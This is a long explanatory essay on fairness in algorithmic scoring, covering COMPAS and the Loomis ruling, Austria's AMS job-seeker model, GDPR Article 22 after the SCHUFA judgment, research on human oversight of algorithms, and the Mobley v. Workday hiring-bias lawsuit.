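The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who will not be rearrested and *y* the average score of those who will. The last two conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its rearrest rate. With rates of 50% and 30%, this gives two equations:

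0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the program must give a score of 0 to everyone who will not be rearrested and 1 to everyone who will. If the groups had the same rearrest rate, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions, including the useless one of giving everybody the same score.

Settling for approximate fairness doesn't help much. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

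### Which condition to give up

Supporters of calibration argue that a score is useless to a judge unless it means the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants, a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the score differently by race. The argument is strong, but calibration alone guarantees little. A program that gave every defendant the rearrest rate of their racial group would be calibrated by race, even though it ignored everything the person had done.

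Calibration can also require a program to use a protected trait such as sex. In Broward County, 61% of men rated high risk were rearrested, compared with 48% of women with the same rating, so the rating overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use.

The argument for equal error rates is that a Black defendant who will not be rearrested has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of the worse label than a white defendant in the same position. But Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants' false positive rate fell to the white level while the label kept its meaning, the program would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to be rearrested, compared with 28% before. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the label's meaning differ between groups, for example by setting a different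 cut-off for each race. That would equalise the errors, but it is direct discrimination on its face, and an American court would be unlikely to allow it.

Another group of critics rejects the choice because both sides treat an arrest as proof of a crime and the absence of an arrest as proof of innocence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that police catch 80% of the offenders in the first group, which lives in a heavily patrolled district, and 60% in the second, which lives elsewhere. The rearrest rates are then 40% and 30%. A program trained on these arrests will rate the first group as higher risk because of the difference in policing, and it will pass a calibration test because the test uses the same arrests.

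This objection probably matters most for minor offences, where an arrest depends heavily on where officers look. ProPublica's definition of rearrest included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence. The objection is a good reason to distrust every row of the table, including the ones that favour ProPublica's case. But it doesn't settle what a judge should do with a defendant, and a judge who sets the score aside will usually read the same arrest record.

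Another option is to change what a high score leads to. The formula fixes how errors divide between groups, but the harm from those errors depends on how the court uses the label. Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide who needs closer supervision and services. If a high score brings a place in a treatment programme, a false positive wastes some public money and a false negative leaves someone without help. At Broward County's error rates, white defendants would then have the stronger complaint, because the score missed almost half of those who were later rearrested.

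This last answer seems the most useful because it reduces the harm from unavoidable mistakes, but it is hard to enforce. COMPAS was supposed to guide treatment, yet Zilly got a longer sentence because of his score.

### Judges and volunteers against the program

The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, so abandoning COMPAS would not have avoided the conflict. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared people's predictions with the program's. Dressel and Farid showed each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, and the participants were no less fair. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

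equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* complained that the study had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those items measure needs such as treatment and do not enter the risk score. That corrects the description of the product, but if two facts predict as well as the company's risk score, it matters little whether the score uses 137 inputs or far fewer.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) gave the more serious reply in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. But the original design had helped the volunteers by giving them only five relevant facts about each defendant and telling them after every answer whether they had been right. Judges sift through much longer files and often never learn whether the defendant reoffended.

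Lin and colleagues then tested volunteers without feedback. When the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, which 11% of the defendants went on to have, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same score as a program that predicted no violence from anyone. Volunteers were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the danger even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

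Comparing rankings avoids that problem. In one state's records, 9% of the people had returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave volunteers 15 facts about each person and no feedback, then checked what share of those who returned to prison fell in the half of the list that each method ranked as riskier. A random half would contain 50% of them. The volunteers' half contained 58%, a rival commercial tool's 74%, and the researchers' own statistical model's 80%. Paul Meehl found the same pattern in 1954. The result suggests that the volunteers' near-tie with COMPAS depended on a short, tidy list of facts.

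*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied the bail decisions of real judges in New York City rather than the judgments of volunteers. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers could take the people whom lenient judges had released, let a program choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compare the results with those of the stricter judges.

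In one simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In the main results for New York, "crime" means failing to appear in court. These figures are the upper ends of the estimates, and they assume that judges would follow the program. Even a much smaller gain would matter to the argument about fairness, because a more accurate method can reduce mistakes in both groups, even if it cannot make the error rates equal.

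Other research also suggests that New York's judges are a poor benchmark. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the judges' decisions rather than differences in risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will offend or fail to appear, according to Courthouse News.

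### Loomis and the secret formula

Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret, so a defendant cannot question it as he could cross-examine a witness. Eric Loomis challenged this secrecy in Wisconsin. He denied the state's accusation that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and taking a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

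Loomis argued that his constitutional right to due process entitled him to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check a formula he was not allowed to see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Courts had earlier condemned sentences based on reports the defendant never saw, but Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading. The trial judge had also said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

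The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. The score may not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Every report containing a score must also warn the judge that the formula is secret, that no one had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often, and that such tools need constant checking as populations change.

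The reasoning does not resolve Loomis's complaint, which was about the weights. Checking the answers is worthwhile, but a defendant whose answers are all correct still cannot show that the formula gives one of them too much importance. The warnings advise judges to be careful but do not specify how much to discount the score. Secrecy is also harder to justify after Dressel and Farid's experiment, because a court could publish a rule based on age and earlier convictions and apparently lose little accuracy.

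Publishing the formula would not have settled the dispute over race, however. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about results that anyone could calculate from the scores and the arrest records, and knowing the formula's weights would not have helped them decide which error rate mattered.

### The same arithmetic for a language model

Chouldechova's formula applies however the label is produced. If a court asked an LLM to read defendants' files and label each defendant "higher risk" or "low risk", anyone could calculate the labels' PPV and two error rates by comparing them with later arrests. The formula would relate those numbers just as it does for COMPAS. Instructing the model to be fair could change which fairness condition its labels violate, but the labels still could not meet every condition while rearrest rates differ between groups.

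Measures of fairness would not conflict if predictions were perfect, but recent models are far from perfect. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found a typical ranking accuracy of 0.74, which means that if one person is rearrested and another is not, the model gives the first the higher score about three times in four. Complicated models did about as well as simple ones, which suggests that the information limits accuracy more than the method does. An LLM can read a probation officer's notes in addition to a form, and may therefore do somewhat better, though the notes also contain the officer's prejudices. Some of the events that determine whether a person is arrested, such as losing a job or meeting a patrol, happen only after the file is written.

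An LLM may also overestimate danger as people do, a weakness COMPAS lacks. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (2026) defends statistical assessments in court partly because they correct the common mistake of expecting someone who was recently violent to be violent again, when most such people are not. Lin and colleagues' volunteers made a similar mistake. An LLM learns from human writing, and people write far more about released prisoners who commit new crimes than about those who don't, so a court would need to test the model for this bias.

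Such a test needs a record of what the model concluded about each person. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because Broward County kept a score for every defendant and Florida's open-records law required the county to release the scores. If a probation officer uses an LLM to draft a report that calls someone "volatile", there may be no score to compare with what the person did next.

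## Job-seeker scores in Austria and credit scores in Germany: when a score becomes a decision

In Wisconsin, a judge may consult a COMPAS score but may not let it determine the sentence. European law similarly distinguishes software that advises from software that decides, and Austrian courts spent five years arguing about how that distinction applied to a model developed by the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), the country's public employment service. AMS handles about 1.2 million spells of unemployment a year and cannot pay for training for everyone. In 2016 it began developing the model to score each job seeker's chance of finding work. Advisers started trying it out in late 2018, and AMS planned to make it compulsory from January 2021.

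### How the Austrian model worked

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter developed the method for AMS at a Viennese research firm and describe it in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018). People go into the high group if the model estimates they have more than a 66% chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. They go into the low group if it estimates they have less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days of work in the next two years. Everyone else goes into the middle group.

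AMS planned to spend the most on the middle group. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), AMS reasoned that people with high prospects would find work anyway and that expensive programmes did little for people with low prospects. It told clients that outside organisations would look after the low group, so that its own advisers would have more time for the middle group. People in the low group would have kept access to most kinds of support, but not to the most expensive training.

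The model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total, *z*, into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Holl and colleagues estimated the points from past cases. In the equation they published for the seven-month forecast, everyone starts with 0.10. A woman loses 0.14, and a woman with care duties loses another 0.15. Care duties don't lower a man's score, because the equation includes them only for women.

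| Person | z | Chance of 90 days' work |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| The same man with care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| The same man with a completed apprenticeship | 0.38 | 59% |
| The same man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| The same woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |

(All six are Austrian, have a steady record of service work and live in a district with a good labour market. All but the apprentice left education after compulsory school.)

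The effect of a deduction depends on which threshold a person is near. One short earlier spell of unemployment adds 0.65, perhaps because it shows that someone can get rehired. That lifts the young man to 68%, into the high group, but the young woman only to 65%, so she stays in the middle group, where AMS meant to offer more help. Near the lower threshold, which uses the two-year forecast, a deduction would instead reduce the help offered and could exclude a woman from an expensive course.

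The model is also coarse. It allows 81,000 combinations of characteristics, and everybody with the same combination gets the same score. Education has three levels, so a doctorate counts the same as a secondary school diploma. Motivation, debt, addiction and housing do not count, as Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, noted in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023).

### The "harsh reality" defence

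AMS defended the deductions as capturing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, if employers hire fewer women, an accurate forecast has to reflect that. Its president said that care duties counted only for women because they had hardly affected men's prospects in the data. AMS (2020) also told its advisers in training slides that the score was a "second opinion" and that the decisions were up to the advisers. The slides listed exceptions, such as fixed rules for young people and anyone with a promised job.

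Allhutter and colleagues replied that a model built on past records carries past discrimination into decisions about who gets help. Groups that employers already avoid are more likely to be placed in the low group and get less support. They may then do worse, and the next version of the model is trained on the results. Advisers could interrupt this loop by departing from the score, and people under 25 kept full support whatever their group. But a policy of equal funding for men and women, which AMS had cited as a protection, had recently ended. Allhutter and colleagues also noted that AMS may lawfully collect data on how employers recruit but used none of it, so the model treats unemployment as a result of the job seeker's own characteristics.

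The defence works for the forecast but not for what AMS planned to do with it. A low chance of finding work could just as well be a reason to give someone more help. To spend money efficiently, AMS needed to know how much a course would change a person's chance:

benefit = chance with the course − chance without it.

A course might raise one person's chance of finding work from 50% to 55% and another's from 20% to 30%. The second person gains twice as much despite having the lower score. An evaluation on the website of the Austrian research institute WIFO, *Algorithmic Profiling*, found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low prospects than for those with medium ones. Moving money to the middle group would therefore not have brought the expected gains. This is a more serious problem for the plan than the deduction for women, because it would remain even if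 nobody objected to any of the coefficients.

The forecasts were also wrong fairly often. Allhutter and colleagues report that between 81% and 86% of the predictions for the low group were correct, depending on the province. Out of every 1,000 people the model rated low, 140 to 190 would have found enough work after all.

### Article 22 and the 2020 ban

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the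 decision.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned AMS from using the model as of January 2021. The authority held that the statute governing AMS did not authorise this kind of profiling clearly enough. It also held that Article 22 applied even though internal guidelines left the final say to advisers, because outsiders could not enforce the guidelines and an adviser might in some cases simply adopt the score. AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on the ground that a decision is not solely automated if an adviser has the final say.

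In almost every scoring system, a person makes the final decision, so Article 22 would rarely apply under that reasoning. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a German case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay what they owe and passes the scores to banks and shops. An applicant turned down by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. If that was correct, nobody had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

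The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. In the German case, a bank that received a poor score refused the loan almost every time. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. It left the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

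The judgment gives no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off clearly is, and one that treats the score as a minor factor among many probably is not. Many lenders fall in between, and whether they are covered depends on evidence of how they use the scores they buy.

### The Austrian case after SCHUFA

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had waited for this judgment and overturned the lower court's decision two weeks later. It held that the adviser's final say did not settle whether the score itself was an automated decision, because a lender also had the final say in the SCHUFA case. Even if training and guidelines showed that advisers considered other factors, the score could still largely determine a person's group. The lower court had not established how much those other factors counted, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof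 sent the case back. It added that the statute governing AMS did not authorise automated decisions of this kind, but left open whether another rule did.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS again, this time with findings about how advisers worked, which PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* summarises. Advisers had to interview each person before deciding on a group. They could see which factors went into a score, ask a colleague at their office to check whether it was plausible, and correct it. The software could not undo a correction. AMS monitored how often advisers corrected scores so that it could intervene if someone always accepted them. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) adds that advisers had to discuss the score with the job seeker and record any disagreement.

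These are good rules, and most offices that use scores have nothing like them. But they mainly show what AMS told its advisers to do. The compulsory system never started, so nobody could observe how advisers behaved once they had to use the score every day. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation, and the court answered that nothing indicated AMS's advisers would.

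The victory was of little use to AMS because the ban had also covered storing the data, so AMS had deleted the whole project in the autumn of 2020 and lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million. AMS's head, Johannes Kopf, said the agency would not revive the model, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still seek an extraordinary appeal, but none appears to have followed.

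### What a company has to explain

If a score counts as an automated decision, the person scored also has a right to an explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description or an account of the person's own case.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because of the agency's automated credit check. The Court held that CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complicated formula is not enough, because few people could understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. One acceptable method is to tell people how far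 different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

Eric Loomis got no such explanation of his COMPAS score, but the Austrian job-seeker model shows what one could offer. An adviser could tell the young woman with a 65% chance that completing an apprenticeship would raise it to 71%. The adviser could also tell her that being a man would raise it to 68%, which she would need to know to complain of discrimination.

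Regulators have begun to enforce the duty to explain automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications. SCHUFA has moved to a simpler score based on twelve criteria, so that people can add up their own points.

In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) held that the right requires proof of a concrete decision that drew on the score. The case concerned a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a lower court thought it enough that the company might have relied on it. The ruling fits the wording of the law, but the proof it requires can be hard to get. A customer who is offered only payment in advance may not know that anyone consulted a score, and the agency may not know what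 the shop did with it.

### The proposed rewriting of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a new version of Article 22. The article is currently worded as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new version would instead list the situations in which companies and authorities may make such decisions, which are the same three as before. This would mostly be a change of wording, because the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

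A more important clause in the proposal would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then rely on the exception for contracts much more easily, because critics could no longer argue that bank staff could read the application. An employment service would gain nothing, since it has no such contract with job seekers and would still need a law authorising its automated decisions. The proposal would leave in place the SCHUFA judgment's broad reading of "decision" and people's right to demand human review.

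The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), the Austrian authority that had banned the AMS model, expected the European Parliament and the member states to negotiate the package for at least two to three years. It still appears to be under negotiation in late 2026.

### Does a human in the loop cure the problem?

Under both the current and the proposed text, a company can avoid Article 22 by having the decision made by a person who does more than approve the score. Ten years before the GDPR applied, the American lawyer Danielle Citron doubted that human involvement of this kind would protect people. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she examined software that American agencies used to award benefits, find parents who owed child support and pick out suspect travellers. Due process requires an agency to tell people why it is acting against them and to hear their side. Citron argued that software undermined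 both duties, because it often left no record of the rules it had applied, and officials at a hearing tended to trust it.

Citron added that programmers change the law when they translate it into code. In Colorado they put more than 900 incorrect rules into a benefits system, and one of those rules cut off health care for women with cancer on grounds that no law allowed. She proposed that agencies keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, teach officials that software makes mistakes, and require them to explain in detail how much they relied on it.

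Ben Green (2022) criticized human oversight more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He reviewed 41 policies and found that most relied on the assumption that people could catch a program's mistakes, which the research did not support. He also argued that such policies do harm by making a faulty system look safe and letting its makers and the agency blame the official who approved the result. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that a program suits the task and that its form of oversight works, and then submit both claims to public review.

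Experiments give Green considerable support. The most relevant to hiring is *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations with advice from what looked like an AI model. In each round, participants read five résumés and chose three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers had prepared the advice themselves, making it either neutral or biased towards one group.

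Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the program's advice was biased, they tended to choose the group it favoured, and did so up to 90% of the time when the bias was severe. Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor.

The design probably overstates how compliant people would be at work. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice, and no colleague would be affected by their choice. But recruiters often choose between nearly equal applicants, and biased advice is hardest to notice then, because each choice looks reasonable by itself.

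Other results seem to conflict with this. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. This eases the worry that people trust computers blindly, but they may still follow bad advice from any source that seems competent.

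Poland had the closest real comparison to the Austrian plan, a system that began sorting unemployed people into three groups in 2014. Clerks could change the group the computer assigned, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. The foundation attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of superiors. Poland abolished the system in 2019 after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis.

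A rate that low limits how many mistakes review can fix. If Austrian advisers had corrected 0.58% of the 1,000 low ratings, they would have changed about six. Even if all six corrections had been right, at least 134 mistakes would have remained.

### When review helps

More frequent corrections are not necessarily better ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of the American bail judges it studied did worse than the program when they overrode its recommendation. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant facts that the program lacked. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone did better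 than the AI.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A program scores each report, and for some time a technical fault made it display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that the program alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, and that staff reduced it to 9. The staff's effect on accuracy was less clear.

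The staff in Allegheny County had information the score left out, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A recruiter working from the same résumé as the program has no extra information. Austrian advisers would have had some, because the interview could reveal debts, poor housing or a strong wish to retrain.

Reviewers can use information only if they have time to gather it, and the Austrian authority had warned that shorter appointments would push advisers into copying the score. Reviewers also need the power to overrule the score without having to justify themselves more than colleagues who accept it. If an override requires a form and a supervisor's signature while acceptance takes one click, the office has in effect made the score the decision.

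When an adviser sees the score also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the advice, though they liked these designs less. AMS called its score a second opinion, which suggests that an adviser should form a first opinion before seeing the score.

Finally, an office needs to record overrides and what happened to the people affected. The override rate alone is ambiguous, because advisers who change 1% of scores may be careless or may have an excellent model. If AMS had tracked how people fared after advisers moved them out of the low group, it could have learned whether its advisers saw something that the model missed. Breaking the record down by sex and nationality would also show whether advisers corrected scores more readily for some groups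 than for others.

### From a regression to a chatbot

Kopf said in 2025 that AMS would probably use AI today instead of a regression. AMS had launched a careers chatbot, the Berufsinfomat, in January 2024, using OpenAI's technology. Users soon found that it suggested computing to a young man and gender studies to a young woman with the same qualifications. The chatbot doesn't sort people into groups or withhold courses, so Article 22 hardly applies to it, and advisers don't have to discuss its answers with users.

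If an employment service used an LLM to assess job seekers' files, the SCHUFA test would apply as it does to any score, but the right to an explanation would be harder to satisfy. Anyone with the Austrian equation can add up the points and see what the deduction for women does. An LLM can write a fluent reason for its assessment, but, as with the résumé screeners, the reason may leave out what changed the result. The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and such a text is poor evidence of that procedure. The agency could instead change one fact in the file, run the model many times and tell the job seeker how often the result changed.

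## The lawsuit against Workday: who answers for a vendor's software

In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a company that only supplied a score as having made a decision. Derek Mobley wants an American court to do something similar. In February 2023 he sued Workday, a California company whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. So far, courts have ruled only on which claims may proceed, not on whether the software discriminated against anybody. Judge Rita Lin had to take Mobley's allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss the claims.

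### More than 100 rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, on IT help desks and in customer service. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his account. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied through Workday's platform for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, and that every employer turned him down. One of them was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

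Mobley's résumé named Morehouse and gave 1995 as the year he graduated. Lin accepted that software could plausibly infer his race and age from these details, but she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday meant to discriminate. Under American case law, knowing that a policy burdens a group is not the same as intending that burden. Mobley may bring the claim back if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's documents, but until then he has to rely on indirect discrimination.

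Workday denies discriminating. It later argued that Mobley and four people who had joined him lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs, and that they had received some interviews or offers through its platform.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

American law forbids discrimination by employers, but Workday was not the employer Mobley was applying to. Lin dismissed the first version of his suit in January 2024, partly for this reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint, arguing that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected that argument because an agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

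His other main argument succeeded. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have given it a job that employers traditionally do, such as turning applicants away. Before the hearing, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) had noted that both sides accepted a test of this kind. At the hearing, Workday argued instead that only the employer is liable for what its agent does.

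Lin tested that position by imagining a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so unless the law covers the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also cited an older case in which an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions. Lin reasoned that if Workday were right, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

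She said, however, that the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used the program to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did play a part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Federal age discrimination law lets people with similar claims opt in to a single suit, called a collective action. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his suit. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must have been something other than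 a recommendation to hire, and either the employer must have received it or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

This was a preliminary ruling with a low standard of proof, and its only effect was to have applicants notified of the suit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might have to go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that people affected by alleged discrimination should not be denied notice because the discrimination was widespread. She also held that applicants did not yet have to show they were qualified, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, though they may have to show it later to receive damages.

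In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a set of AI features from a company Workday had acquired. The *Order re Opt-In Plan* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California then set up an online form where people list the employers they applied to through Workday. Applicants can usually remember an employer's name but cannot know whether that employer had switched the AI on. More than 15,000 people have joined, and Workday now argues that its AI may never have scored most of them.

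### The rulings and motions of 2026

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can cover Workday's treatment of applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she had called Workday's contrary argument "odd", since it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

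On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which lets one case decide the claims of everyone who fits a description, without each person having to join. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current staff and so reproduces existing biases, which Workday disputes. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class action and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

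### Proving indirect discrimination by software

The plaintiffs have to identify a specific practice, show a disparity between groups and show that the practice caused it. Even then, the defendant can try to justify the practice. In 2024 Lin asked only whether Mobley's account was plausible. A trial will require evidence, and software makes each of the three points hard to prove.

The plaintiffs are challenging Workday's "AI recommendation system". The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), complained that the court mostly used this phrase without defining it, and Workday denies that a single such system exists. The challenge covers three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds earlier applicants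 whom a recruiter might consider again. According to Workday, two companies built these features on different data, and each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. If so, bias in Fetch would not prove bias in Candidate Skills Match, and the plaintiffs may have to prove their case separately for each feature.

Combining many employers also makes a disparity hard to measure. Suppose a tool ignores age entirely and two employers use it for different kinds of job.

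| | Older applicants recommended | Younger applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Employer B | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both together | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

Neither employer's figures show any disparity, but the total shows a large one, because more older people applied to the employer that recommends few applicants. In other cases the total can hide a real disparity. A statistician can avoid both errors by comparing applicants for the same vacancy before adding up the results, but this requires knowing their ages. Workday says that the data it handed over contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Graduation years could stand in for age, and in 2025 Lin suggested using them to find people to notify. But some older applicants leave those dates out because they fear discrimination,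 so they would be missing from the figures.

It is even harder to establish what caused a rejection. A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a program sent it, but doesn't show whose rule the program applied. The employment lawyers Rachel See and Annette Tyman (2024) pointed out in *Mobley v. Workday* that the employer may have set a simple "knockout" rule, such as a minimum qualification. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not.

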